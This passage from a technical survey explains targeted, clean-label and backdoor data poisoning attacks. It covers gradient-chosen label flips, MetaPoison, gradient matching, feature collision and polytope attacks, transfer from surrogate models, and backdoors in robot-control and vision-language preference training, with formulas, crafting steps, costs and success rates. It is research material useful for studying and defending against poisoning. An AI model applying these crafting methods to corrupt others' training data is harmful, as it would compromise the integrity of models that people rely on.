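Optimization has a clearer advantage over random label flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who controls some of the examples in each round of training and can change a limited number of their labels. The attacker computes the gradient that clean training would produce, then chooses the flips that turn the actual gradient furthest away from it. For a linear classifier with several classes, the score for changing an example x from class y to class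 c is

(Δc − Δy) · x

where Δc and Δy are the parts of the clean gradient that belong to the two classes. The attacker flips the labels with the highest positive scores, which is provably the best choice for that round.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. In a test on two digits, the attacker also did more damage when it could choose from many examples than when it could flip more of the labels in a small group, even with the same total number of flips. But this attacker reads the model's weights in every epoch (one pass over the training data) and chooses new flips each time, which someone who only uploads data before training cannot do. For attackers without this access, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi outline a version that trains a surrogate model on the examples the attacker controls.

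### Unrolling a few training steps

Huang and colleagues designed MetaPoison for deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. Instead of following the whole training run, the attacker looks two steps ahead. Starting from a surrogate's current weights θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀; D ∪ P)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁; D ∪ P)

and then changes the poisons P to lower G(θ₂), where α is the learning rate. Because the poisons affect both training steps, the attacker has to trace their effect back through both.

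Huang and colleagues stop at two steps because, under mild conditions, most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, and because numerical errors build up over longer sequences. Looking further ahead also ties the poisons more closely to one training run, which the victim will not repeat.

The attacker can't predict which training runs the poisons will face, so they average G over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the end of its schedule starts again from new random weights. The poisons therefore have to work both early and late in training, and for many different initial weights.

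The attacker repeats this 60 times. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about 6 GPU-hours with a small network. Geiping and colleagues put the total computation, including training the surrogates, at the equivalent of about 8,900 epochs. Both unrolled steps use the clean data, so the attacker needs the victim's data or a substitute for it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had the actual CIFAR-10 images.

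When poisons made up 1 percent of the training data, the attack succeeded 40–90 percent of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes involved. An earlier attack that works on internal features never succeeded against the same kind of victim. When the victim instead fine-tuned a network that the attacker also had, 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for 100 percent success. Poisons crafted on one of the three architectures also worked on the others, though less well from a VGG13 surrogate to a ResNet20 victim.

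Zheng and Li reduced the computation further. Their attacker first works out the small change in the weights that would make the surrogate more likely to give the wrong answer for the target, then alters the poisons so that the same change would lower their training loss. This takes only ordinary gradients, computed before and after the change, without backpropagating through training. For 500 poisons, each step on the two larger networks took about half as long as with MetaPoison. The attack succeeded 97.8 percent of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 75–88 percent of the time when the attacker guessed it wrong. These figures come from only three target images per setting, and the poisons also contained a faint watermark of the target.

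### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, starts from the mislabeled copy of the target. Each training step on that copy would push the weights toward the wrong answer. An attacker who can't add it to the training data can try to make correctly labeled images push the weights in the same direction.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and let h be the sum of the gradients on the poisons with their normal labels. Both depend on the surrogate's weights θ. The attacker minimizes

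B = 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, called their gradient alignment. B is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. B doesn't depend on their lengths, which helps because gradients vary greatly in size during training. In one test, matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions lowered the attack's success rate from 91 to 61 percent.

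The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed.
2. The attacker selects some training images from the class that the target should end up in.
3. The attacker adds random noise to these images, changing no pixel by more than a limit ε on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
4. For 250 steps, the attacker randomly shifts, crops or flips the poisons as a victim might, computes B, and adjusts the noise to lower it without exceeding the limit.
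5. The attacker repeats the process from eight different random starts and keeps the poisons with the lowest B.

The attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set for this, because B contains only the gradients on the target and the poisons. The clean data matters only through the pretrained network's weights, which the attacker may be able to download. One set of weights is enough because the attacker doesn't simulate any further training.

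The method relies on an assumption about the victim, however. If the victim takes a small training step of size α, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

−α ‖∇G‖ ‖∇L‖ cos γ

where γ is the angle between the two gradients. The attacker's loss therefore falls as long as the cosine is positive and the step is small enough. But the attacker arranges this at only one set of weights, and the victim will pass through many others.

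Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training but did not prove that it carries over. They found that it stayed positive on average in a poisoned run, while in a clean run training tended to push the target away from the wrong label. They also note that without a limit on the changes, the best poison would be the target image itself, which matches the target's gradient at any weights. Under the limit, the attacker has to use an imitation that may work less reliably.

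### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In their 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues used ten targets and trained eight new victim models for each. The attacker could alter 1 percent of the training images, with a perturbation bound of ε = 16. The attack always succeeded against a ResNet-18 trained without random cropping and flipping. When the victim did crop and flip the images, success fell to 32.5 percent, but it rose back to 91 percent if the attacker correctly guessed this and did the same while making the poisons.

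In the same series of tests, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5 percent of the time against a ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that MetaPoison's settings may not have suited the larger pixel changes used in their tests.

They also ran the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which has 100 targets and a stricter limit of ε = 8. The victims included two architectures that the attacker had not used in the first two rows below.

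| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Earlier attacks succeeded at most 4 percent of the time in this benchmark. Adding more copies of the same surrogate did not improve the attack on VGG11, but including VGG11 among the surrogates raised success from below 10 percent to 35 percent. The attacker did not need to know which of the three architectures the victim would use, as long as the surrogates included it.

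ImageNet has more than a million training images, so needing less compute mattered more there. The attacker used public pretrained networks and made the poisons in under four GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days. The attack succeeded against 80 percent of newly trained ResNet-18 victims with 0.05 percent of the images altered and ε = 8. Poisons made on one architecture could also work on others. Geiping and colleagues trained each ImageNet victim only once per target, usually for ten targets, so the percentages are rough.

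The attack also worked when some data was missing. In one test, the surrogate and the victim each trained on a different random half of ImageNet, and the victim's half left out some of the poisons. The attack succeeded in four of five runs.

Later evidence suggests that results based on a few targets can be misleading. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) tested gradient matching on the ten CIFAR-10 targets it rated hardest to attack and the ten it rated easiest. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 64 percent of the time on the hard targets and every time on the easy ones. Poisoning 5 percent raised success on the hard targets to only 73 percent, about the same as poisoning 0.1 percent achieved on the easy targets. An attacker who can choose among several targets may gain more by picking an easy one than by adding poisons.

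### What the attacker gains from optimization

The main advantage of optimized poisons is that they can be clean-label, so the attacker can post them online and let the victim label them. But whether they pass a human check depends on how much the attacker changes them. Zheng and Li show a MetaPoison image in which the permitted color change turned a dog green.

Small changes can also make poisons harder to detect automatically. In one test by Geiping and colleagues, a filter that removed 500 suspicious images caught 248 poisons, while removing 500 at random would have caught about 200. The attacker also needs no trigger.

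Optimized attacks can need fewer poisons than random label flips, but they have less of an advantage over other heuristics. On linear classifiers, the BetaPoisoning heuristic matched bilevel optimization attacks with the same number of poisons. For a single target, a mislabeled copy of the target is hard to beat if the attacker can get it into the training set.

Optimization also allows unusual aims. Huang and colleagues altered images of birds so that the victim model would no longer classify a particular target bird as a bird, much as someone might alter their own photos to avoid recognition later. With 10 percent poisons, the model misclassified the target every time.

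In return, the attacker has to make more assumptions, and the mistakes that matter depend on the method.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Computing cost | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | The possible labels and a way to change them | Almost none | Little depends on a guess, but each flip may do little damage |
| Mislabeled copy of the target | The target input and control of its label | Almost none | If the victim corrects the label, the copy supports the right answer |
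| Trigger with a chosen label | The task, its labels and a way to set them | Almost none | The backdoor may fail if the victim's processing removes the trigger |
| BetaPoisoning | Similar data and a linear victim | About 11 seconds for 100 digit poisons | A nonlinear victim may be able to fit the poisons as exceptions |
| Label flips chosen by gradient | The model's weights in every epoch | One scoring of the available examples per round | The chosen flips may be no longer the most damaging ones |
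| Exact gradient | Training data, model and loss, with a well-defined optimum | Up to 4.9 hours for 75 poisons on a linear model | The attacker misjudges how far each poison moves the weights |
| MetaPoison | Training data or a substitute, likely architectures and the target | About 6 GPU-hours for 500 CIFAR-10 poisons | Success can fall on another architecture, but some poisons still transfer |
| Gradient matching | A pretrained network, the images to alter and the target | Under 4 GPU-hours for ImageNet | Success fell from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker ignored cropping and flipping, and was only 8% on VGG11 with a ResNet-18 surrogate |

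## Crafting poisons on surrogate models

An attacker without access to the victim's model can craft optimized poisons on surrogate models. To test the poisons before releasing them, the attacker can train models other than the surrogates on the poisoned data and check how they classify the target. The attacker then posts the poisons, for example where a web scraper will find them. The victim collects and labels them, then trains a model out of the attacker's sight.

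*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who cannot query the victim's model but knows enough about the victim's data to collect a similar training set.

The test on other models shows whether the poisons work only on the surrogates used to craft them. Researchers often skip this test and count every set of poisons, including those that a careful attacker would have held back. Their results therefore measure what Suciu and colleagues call potential success.

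Researchers also usually train the victim models themselves, but Google's Cloud AutoML allowed a more realistic test because it trained models on uploaded images without revealing the architecture or settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons crafted on a ResNet20 and had the service train 20 models, two for each of ten targets. With 0.5 percent of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15 percent of the time. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet for a single target and trained five models. All five ranked the attacker's label among their top five answers, but only one ranked it first. This test allowed pixel changes of up to 32, four times the limit in their main ImageNet result.

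### Feature collision

Researchers improved transfer step by step in one family of clean-label attacks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) introduced the first of these, feature collision. The victim downloads a feature extractor, leaves it unchanged and trains only the last layer. The attacker does not know the training data but has the same extractor, and so does not have to guess which surrogate to use.

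The attacker picks a base image b from the class that the target t should end up in, and turns it into a poison p:

choose p to minimize ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f gives an image's internal features. The first term pulls the poison's features toward the target's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the base image, so that a person will give it the base image's label. β balances the two terms. When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to move to put the poison on the correct side. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too.

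Shafahi and colleagues tested their attack on a classifier for dogs and fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poison, and the attack succeeded every time. An earlier attack had succeeded 57 percent of the time on the same task. The conditions favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. They warn that a 100 percent success rate is not generally achievable. They ran no black-box tests.

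Even with the right starting weights, the attack is harder if the victim retrains every layer. In an example with CIFAR-10 images, a single poison failed because training changed the early layers, which moved the poison's features back among those of its own class but left the target's where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint watermark of the target. This succeeded in about 60 percent of 30 trials in which the attacker wanted a bird classified as a dog. Training pulled the target's features across the decision boundary together with the poisons', and the boundary hardly moved this time.

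### Why a collision can miss

A two-feature example shows what happens when the victim uses a different feature extractor from the surrogate's. Positions are measured from the target, so the target is always at (0, 0). On the surrogate, the attacker places the poison at (0, 0) too, so no classifier using these features can separate the two.

The victim's extractor computes slightly different features and puts the poison at (0, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the poison from the target. If the other training data allows such a line, the victim can classify both correctly, and the attack fails. Optimizing the poison further on the surrogate would not help, because the distance between the poison and the target is already zero there.

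One obvious remedy is to make the poisons collide with the target on several surrogates at once. A group of surrogates used together is called an ensemble. For k poisons and m surrogates with extractors f₁ to fₘ, the attacker minimizes

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(pⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The division stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. However, each poison now has to match the target in hundreds or thousands of features on every surrogate. Zhu and colleagues found that the optimization often achieved this by making the target visible in the poison. In one example, a fish appeared in pictures of hooks.

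### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, Convex Polytope, places a weaker requirement on each poison. A linear classifier has flat boundaries, so if it puts several points in one class, it also puts every weighted average of them in that class. These averages fill a region called the convex hull, which for three points in a plane is a triangle. Zhu and colleagues proved that if a target is inside the hull of the poisons, every linear classifier that labels all the poisons correctly also gives the target their label, but this is not guaranteed for a target outside the hull.

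The attacker therefore tries to place the target inside the hull on every surrogate, by minimizing

½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The weights cᵢⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1 for each surrogate. They can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie in a different part of each surrogate's hull. The attacker finds the best weights for the current poisons, adjusts the images slightly, and repeats this up to 4,000 times while keeping each pixel within a fixed limit.

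Zhu and colleagues tried to make victim models classify frogs as ships. For each of 50 target frog images, they put five poisons among the 500 images used to train the victim's last layer. The attacker had 18 surrogates, three for each of six architectures. Each victim had either one of these architectures, with different weights, or one of two that the attacker had not used. Feature Collision never succeeded more than half the time on any architecture, while Convex Polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more on most of them.

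The setup favored the attacker in two ways. The surrogates and the victims' extractors were trained on the same 48,000 images, and Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim fit the 500 images very closely.

### Moving the target to the center

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng et al., 2020) identified a weakness in Convex Polytope. Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target touches the edge of the hull, so the optimization does not move the target further inside. A small difference in the victim's features can then leave the target outside the hull. Searching for the weights is also slow, taking about 15 of the roughly 17 GPU-hours needed per target to craft five poisons with 18 surrogates.

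Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, gives every poison the same weight:

½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

Bullseye Polytope's loss is zero only when the target is at the average position of the poisons. Feature collision pulls each poison onto the target separately, while Bullseye Polytope, which weights the poisons equally, lets them stay far from the target as long as their average matches it. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore point out that Zhu and colleagues were wrong to describe feature collision on an ensemble as Convex Polytope with equal weights.

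The table continues the sketch with two possible victims. One victim's extractor shifts the poisons up by 1 relative to the target, and the other's shifts them down by 1.

| Attack | Poisons on the surrogate | Shifted up by 1 | Shifted down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | (0, 0) | Target outside | Target outside |
| Convex Polytope | (−3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 6) | Target outside | Target inside |
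| Bullseye Polytope | (−3, −2), (3, −2), (0, 4) | Target inside | Target inside |

The mathematical guarantee will seldom hold exactly in real feature spaces. The hull of five points has at most four dimensions, while an extractor may output thousands of features, so almost any shift will move the target at least slightly outside the hull. The victim may also mislabel some poisons. In one series of tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, victims classified only 84 percent of the poisons according to their labels. Zhu and colleagues argue that being near the hull may still be enough, and that more positions are near a hull than near a single poison.

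Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the frog experiment with the same eight architectures. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested a white-box attacker in their main experiments. The results below are for victims that train only the last layer.

| Attack | White-box success | Success on other models | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 100% | Not tested | 1,099 targets |
| Convex Polytope | Not tested | Near or above 50% on most architectures | 50 targets on each of 8 architectures |
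| Bullseye Polytope | Not tested | 42.5%, compared with 37.25% for Convex Polytope | 50 targets on each of 8 architectures |

The Bullseye Polytope row gives the results after 800 crafting steps. The gap of about 5 points is less certain than it would be with 400 independent trials, because all eight victims for a given target trained on the same five poisons. The difference in crafting time is much clearer. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes to run 4,000 steps, while Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes.

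To check whether centering the target mattered, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially on architectures the attacker had not used. This suggests the improvement came from the target's central position and not just from fixing the weights in advance.

Adding poisons also raised success, from 28 percent with three to 57.75 percent with ten, although it did not bring the poisons' average closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the victim's training set contained clean images of the target's class that were very close to the target. Additional poisons can outnumber these images, but larger pixel changes don't remove the images, which may be why tripling the pixel limit raised success by less than one percentage point.

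Success also depended on the choice of classes. A stronger version of the attack succeeded 41 percent of the time across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47 percent when the attacker wanted frogs labeled as ships. It succeeded in 58 percent of trials when the attacker wanted the label "truck" but in only 16 percent for "airplane".

### Preparing for an unknown victim

An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can craft poisons on an ensemble of architectures to help them transfer. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where the attacker had only one surrogate, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 percent of the time on that same network but at most 10 percent on any other. The benchmark's stricter limit on pixel changes may explain part of the difference from the frog experiment.

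The attacker must train or download each model in the ensemble, then run the poisons through every model at each step. Geiping and colleagues describe the benefit as modest but stable, and left ensembles out of their ImageNet experiments because of the extra computation.

Some attacks can work with surrogates of only one architecture. Zheng and Li criticize Convex Polytope for relying on several architectures, and their own attack usually transferred to other architectures when it used eight surrogates of a single one. The choice of architecture can matter, however. Huang and colleagues' poisons succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on other architectures when crafted on ResNet20, but transferred less well when crafted on VGG13. They suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers and may keep the poisons from fitting one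 network too closely.

Attackers can use dropout to prepare poisons for a victim model whose weights they don't know. At each crafting step, the attacker switches off a random selection of the surrogate's neurons and scales up the rest to compensate. Each step therefore uses a slightly different network, which gives some of the variety of a larger ensemble without using more memory.

The drawback is a noisier calculation. Bullseye Polytope had trouble converging on good poisons, so Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features over three random selections per step. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points against victims that retrained every layer. In tests where victims retrained only the last layer, it nearly doubled the crafting time, from 47 to 88 minutes. Convex Polytope did not benefit from the averaging.

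Matching several layers is meant for a victim that retrains the feature extractor. Convex Polytope almost never worked on such victims when the attacker used only the last layer's features. Knowing the victim's architecture did not solve the problem, since the success rate was zero on ResNet50, which was among the surrogates, and highest on ResNet18, which was not. Zhu and colleagues think larger networks are better at learning to tell the target from the poisons.

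They therefore divided each surrogate into blocks and surrounded the target with poisons in the feature space of each block's output. The success rate rose above 60 percent on all four architectures used as surrogates. Aghakhani and colleagues applied the same idea to Bullseye Polytope. With averaged dropout, its success rate across eight architectures was 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, and it took 98 minutes instead of 1,180. Both attacks failed on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'.

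Poisons crafted by matching features can fail when the victim trains from scratch. When Geiping and colleagues compared attacks on newly trained ResNet-18 models, the feature collision and Bullseye Polytope objectives succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. Gradient matching, which uses the gradients of all layers, succeeded 90 percent of the time.

Simulated augmentation prepares the poisons for a victim that randomly crops and flips its images. It adds little computation, but the attacker has to guess which augmentations the victim uses. Geiping and colleagues conclude that it can replace an ensemble, since one surrogate with simulated augmentation had a 91 percent success rate, compared with 79 percent for an ensemble of eight without it. Their table indicates that the ensemble's victims did not crop or flip images, but this is probably a mistake, since a single surrogate without simulated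 augmentation succeeded every time against such victims.

### When the choice of surrogate hardly matters

In some attacks, the choice of surrogate makes little difference. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack on robot-control models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions into movements. The trigger is the starting position of a robot arm. The attacker can change the training data but does not know the victim's model. Someone, such as a maintenance technician, must later set the arm to the trigger position.

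The attacker chooses that starting position by running a genetic search on a surrogate. The search repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates to find a position that makes the surrogate fail its task, leaves its normal behavior intact and differs only slightly from the usual position. The attacker then gives 10 percent of the training recordings this starting position and reverses their movements.

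Guo and colleagues tried five surrogates and three victim models. They describe the differences between surrogates as less than 5 percent, and in their table all 15 combinations had success rates between 89.1 and 90.3 percent.

These results do not show whether the attacker needs a surrogate, because Guo and colleagues did not report the success rate for a randomly chosen trigger. The reversed movements, which need no model, account for much of the effect. On five tasks with one victim model, the attack succeeded 89–92 percent of the time with reversed movements and 68–76 percent with random ones. The attack therefore resembles BadNets, where the attacker also controls the labels and can use almost any pattern as the trigger. A large shift in the starting position might work without a surrogate, though people would be more likely to notice it. The search may be useful mainly for finding a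 small shift that the model can still learn.

The attack counts as successful whenever the robot fails its task, but an unusual starting position might cause some failures even without poisoned data. Guo and colleagues don't report how often a clean model fails from the trigger position. Measuring this, and poisoning another model with a random shift of the same size, would show how much the surrogate contributes.

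## Why poisons transfer from surrogate to victim

A poison crafted on a surrogate works on the victim only if the two models respond to it similarly. Demontis and colleagues expressed this as a formula that relates the damage to the gradients of both models. They derived it for test-time attacks, where the victim's weights stay fixed, and then extended it to poisoning.

### The formula for a test-time attack

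Let ℓ(x) be the victim's loss on an input x. The attacker wants to raise this loss by adding a change δ to the input, with a length of at most ε. For small changes the loss is nearly linear:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights. For an image, it measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel's value.

The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ, but can compute the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂. The change that raises the surrogate's loss most has length ε and points along that gradient:

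δ̂ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Inserting this into the first equation gives the increase in the victim's loss:

Δℓ = ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε × S × R

S is the size of the victim's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Since R is at most 1, the increase can't exceed εS, which is what a white-box attacker would achieve. If R is zero, the attack has no effect, and if R is negative, the attack lowers the victim's loss.

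Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (1, 0), the victim's is (1.2, 1.6) and ε is 0.1. The victim's gradient has size 2, so the white-box gain is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The alignment is 1.2/(1 × 2) = 0.6, so the transferred attack's gain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

| Change to the input | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0), best for the surrogate | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| (0.06, 0.08), best for the victim | 0.06 | 0.2 |

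A large effect on the surrogate is not evidence of a large effect on the victim, because the size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out of the formula for the rise in the victim's loss. If that gradient were (10, 0), the attacker would measure a gain of 1 on the surrogate, but the victim's loss would still rise by only 0.12.

### Size, alignment and variance

The size S depends only on the victim. Models with weak regularization tend to have larger gradients, which makes them easier to attack. However, Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing S between learning algorithms. In their test-time experiments on digits, a logistic regression classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

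The alignment R depends on both the surrogate and the victim, so it can be used to compare different kinds of surrogates. R compares how the two models respond to the same pixels, so it can be computed even if their weights have nothing in common. The cosine in Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching instead compares the weight gradients of the poisons and the target within one model. An attacker can't measure R without access to the victim.

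The third quantity, the variance of the loss landscape, does not appear in the formula. The formula describes one small step, whereas a real attack takes many steps across a curved surface and may stop at a peak that exists only in that surrogate. To measure this risk, Demontis and colleagues train surrogates on different samples of data and compute the variance of their loss at the attack point:

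V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]²

If V is high, a surrogate trained on another sample would have its peaks elsewhere, so an attack could fail even against the same type of model trained on different data. Complex models usually have higher variance.

### What changes for poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker starts with a poison p, such as a mislabeled digit, and changes its pixels to raise the retrained model's loss on clean validation data. Demontis and colleagues use the same linear approximation as before, so the gain is again ε × S × R. The gradients now come from the exact-gradient method, with the validation loss as G. They depend on how each model would retrain, so two models that give identical answers can respond differently to a poison. In the threshold example, a surrogate with 9 points in class A and a victim with 99 both have their threshold at 5, so any input that fools one fools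 the other. But moving a poison by one unit moves the surrogate's threshold by 0.05 and the victim's by only 0.005. The gradients align perfectly because both thresholds move in the same direction, but the victim's gradient is ten times smaller.

Regularization can also change the direction of the gradient. A squared penalty on the weights adds a constant λ to the curvature H in every direction. Suppose the data alone give a curvature of 9 in one direction and 0 in the other, and ∇G is (1, 1). With λ = 1, the term H⁻¹∇G in the exact-gradient formula is (0.1, 1), which points almost entirely in the second direction. With λ = 900, its two components are almost equal. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.78, although the data and the type of model are the same.

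Some attackers ignore retraining and make poisons with the simpler test-time calculation. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on radio receivers that keep retraining on known signals. The attacker perturbs those signals to raise a surrogate's current loss. Wu, Jiang and colleagues cite the formula as a reason to use a general-purpose neural network as the surrogate, because a more specialized one might align poorly with an unknown receiver.

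### Which surrogates worked

Demontis and colleagues tested their explanation on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. The training set had 500 digits, and the attacker used another 1,000 to measure the damage while crafting poisons. The attacker added up to 125 poisons, or 20 percent of the enlarged training set. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

The surrogates were logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines with straight or curved boundaries, each with strong and weak regularization. The victims also included neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees). In a second experiment, a classifier trained on 300 photographs of six people had to distinguish the most photographed person from the others.

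When the attacker had full knowledge, poisoning damaged weakly regularized victims more than strongly regularized ones of the same type. In transfer attacks, the best surrogates generally had regularization similar to the victim's. The exceptions were strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear victims overall. Gradient alignment correlated with the share of white-box damage that the transferred poisons achieved.

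In test-time attacks, by contrast, strongly regularized surrogates worked best on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss landscape for poisoning is fairly stable for most classifiers, so variance matters less and alignment matters more. For support vector machines, surrogates with higher variance transferred better. Demontis and colleagues advise poisoners to find out how strongly the victim model is regularized, which may be difficult for an outsider.

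The evidence for this advice comes mainly from the digit data. On the face data, strongly and weakly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly in average transfer, probably because the training sets were small.

Choosing a surrogate for test-time attacks may not be simple either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning (2025)* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to white-box attacks and took one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. For nine attacks, the correlation between how robust the surrogate was and how well the attack transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Robustness differs from regularization, however, and ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

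Some transferred poisons did more damage than the white-box attack on the same victim. This would be impossible if the linear formula were exact, because R can't exceed 1. But the white-box attacker also has to search a curved surface and can get stuck at a poor local peak. Cinà and colleagues note in their survey that optimizing against a smoother objective can give equally good or better solutions.

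Random forests were quite resistant, as were neural networks when the poisons came from strongly regularized linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victims have enough capacity to fit a few odd examples without changing their other predictions. But the researchers could not craft poisons directly on a random forest, because it has no gradient. The forests may be hard to poison, or the surrogates may have been poor substitutes.

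### Transfer between neural networks

The two-level problem was too difficult for neural networks, so Demontis and colleagues did not craft poisons on them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later crafted such poisons with an attack called TGDA, which trains a generator network to turn clean images into poisons that keep their original labels. TGDA uses the exact-gradient formula but does not train the surrogate to its optimum each time. By default, it alternates one generator update with 20 surrogate updates.

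The transfer experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 42,000 training images and a poisoning rate of 3 percent. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each victim lost after training from scratch on the poisoned data.

| Surrogate | Logistic regression victim | Fully connected network victim | Convolutional network victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
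| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The poisons made on logistic regression barely affected the neural networks, and those made on the fully connected network barely affected logistic regression. The poisons made on the convolutional network worked on all three models. All the drops in accuracy were small in absolute terms, but the convolutional network originally misclassified only 0.87 percent of the digits, so a drop of 1.11 points more than doubled its errors.

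Poisons from the convolutional network did more damage to logistic regression (3.22 points) than the white-box attack did (2.79 points). Part of this difference is due to the white-box attack's settings. When Lu and colleagues used 20 generator updates for each surrogate update, the white-box attack's damage rose to 3.06 points, but this took about ten times as much computation.

The results don't fit the linear formula well. Under the formula, the damage from a transferred attack divided by the white-box damage to the same victim should equal R. R is the cosine between the two models' gradients, so it is the same whichever model is the surrogate. But poisons from the convolutional network did 115 percent of the white-box damage to logistic regression, while poisons from logistic regression did only 24 percent of the white-box damage to the convolutional network. These figures measure accuracy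 rather than loss, but such a large asymmetry suggests that the two attacks found very different kinds of poison.

The images support this. The poisons made on logistic regression were visibly distorted, while those made on the neural networks looked much like ordinary digits. A neural network may treat distorted digits as exceptions, as Demontis and colleagues suggested for their own victims, whereas poisons that look normal are harder to separate from the clean data. This could explain why the convolutional network was a good surrogate, but not why the fully connected network was a poor one for logistic regression. Three models and one dataset are too few to conclude that complex surrogates are generally better.

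### Where the linear approximation fails

A linear approximation is accurate only for small changes. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show how it fails in a backdoor attack on a linear model with many features. They vary the strength α of the trigger in the training data but keep the trigger at test time the same. For squared loss and a typical trigger, the model's response to the trigger is approximately

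Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. For a weak trigger, the response grows in proportion to α, as a linear account predicts. It peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model learns little from them. An attacker who extrapolated from weak triggers would choose one that is too strong. Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5 percent poisons.

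Training can also move the weights too far for an approximation made at the starting weights to stay accurate. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacks models trained on pairs of better and worse answers to questions about images. The attacker changes the images imperceptibly and keeps the correct rankings. To choose the changes, the attacker computes gradients only at the public starting weights and treats the victim's training as a single step. The error in this approximation is at most proportional to the square of the distance the weights move. If the weights kept moving in the same direction, ten times as many steps would increase the predicted effect tenfold but the possible error a hundredfold.

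The attack still succeeded in up to 98 percent of cases with 2 percent of the data poisoned. So the approximation can be useful even when the guarantee is weak, at least against a victim who starts from weights the attacker has.

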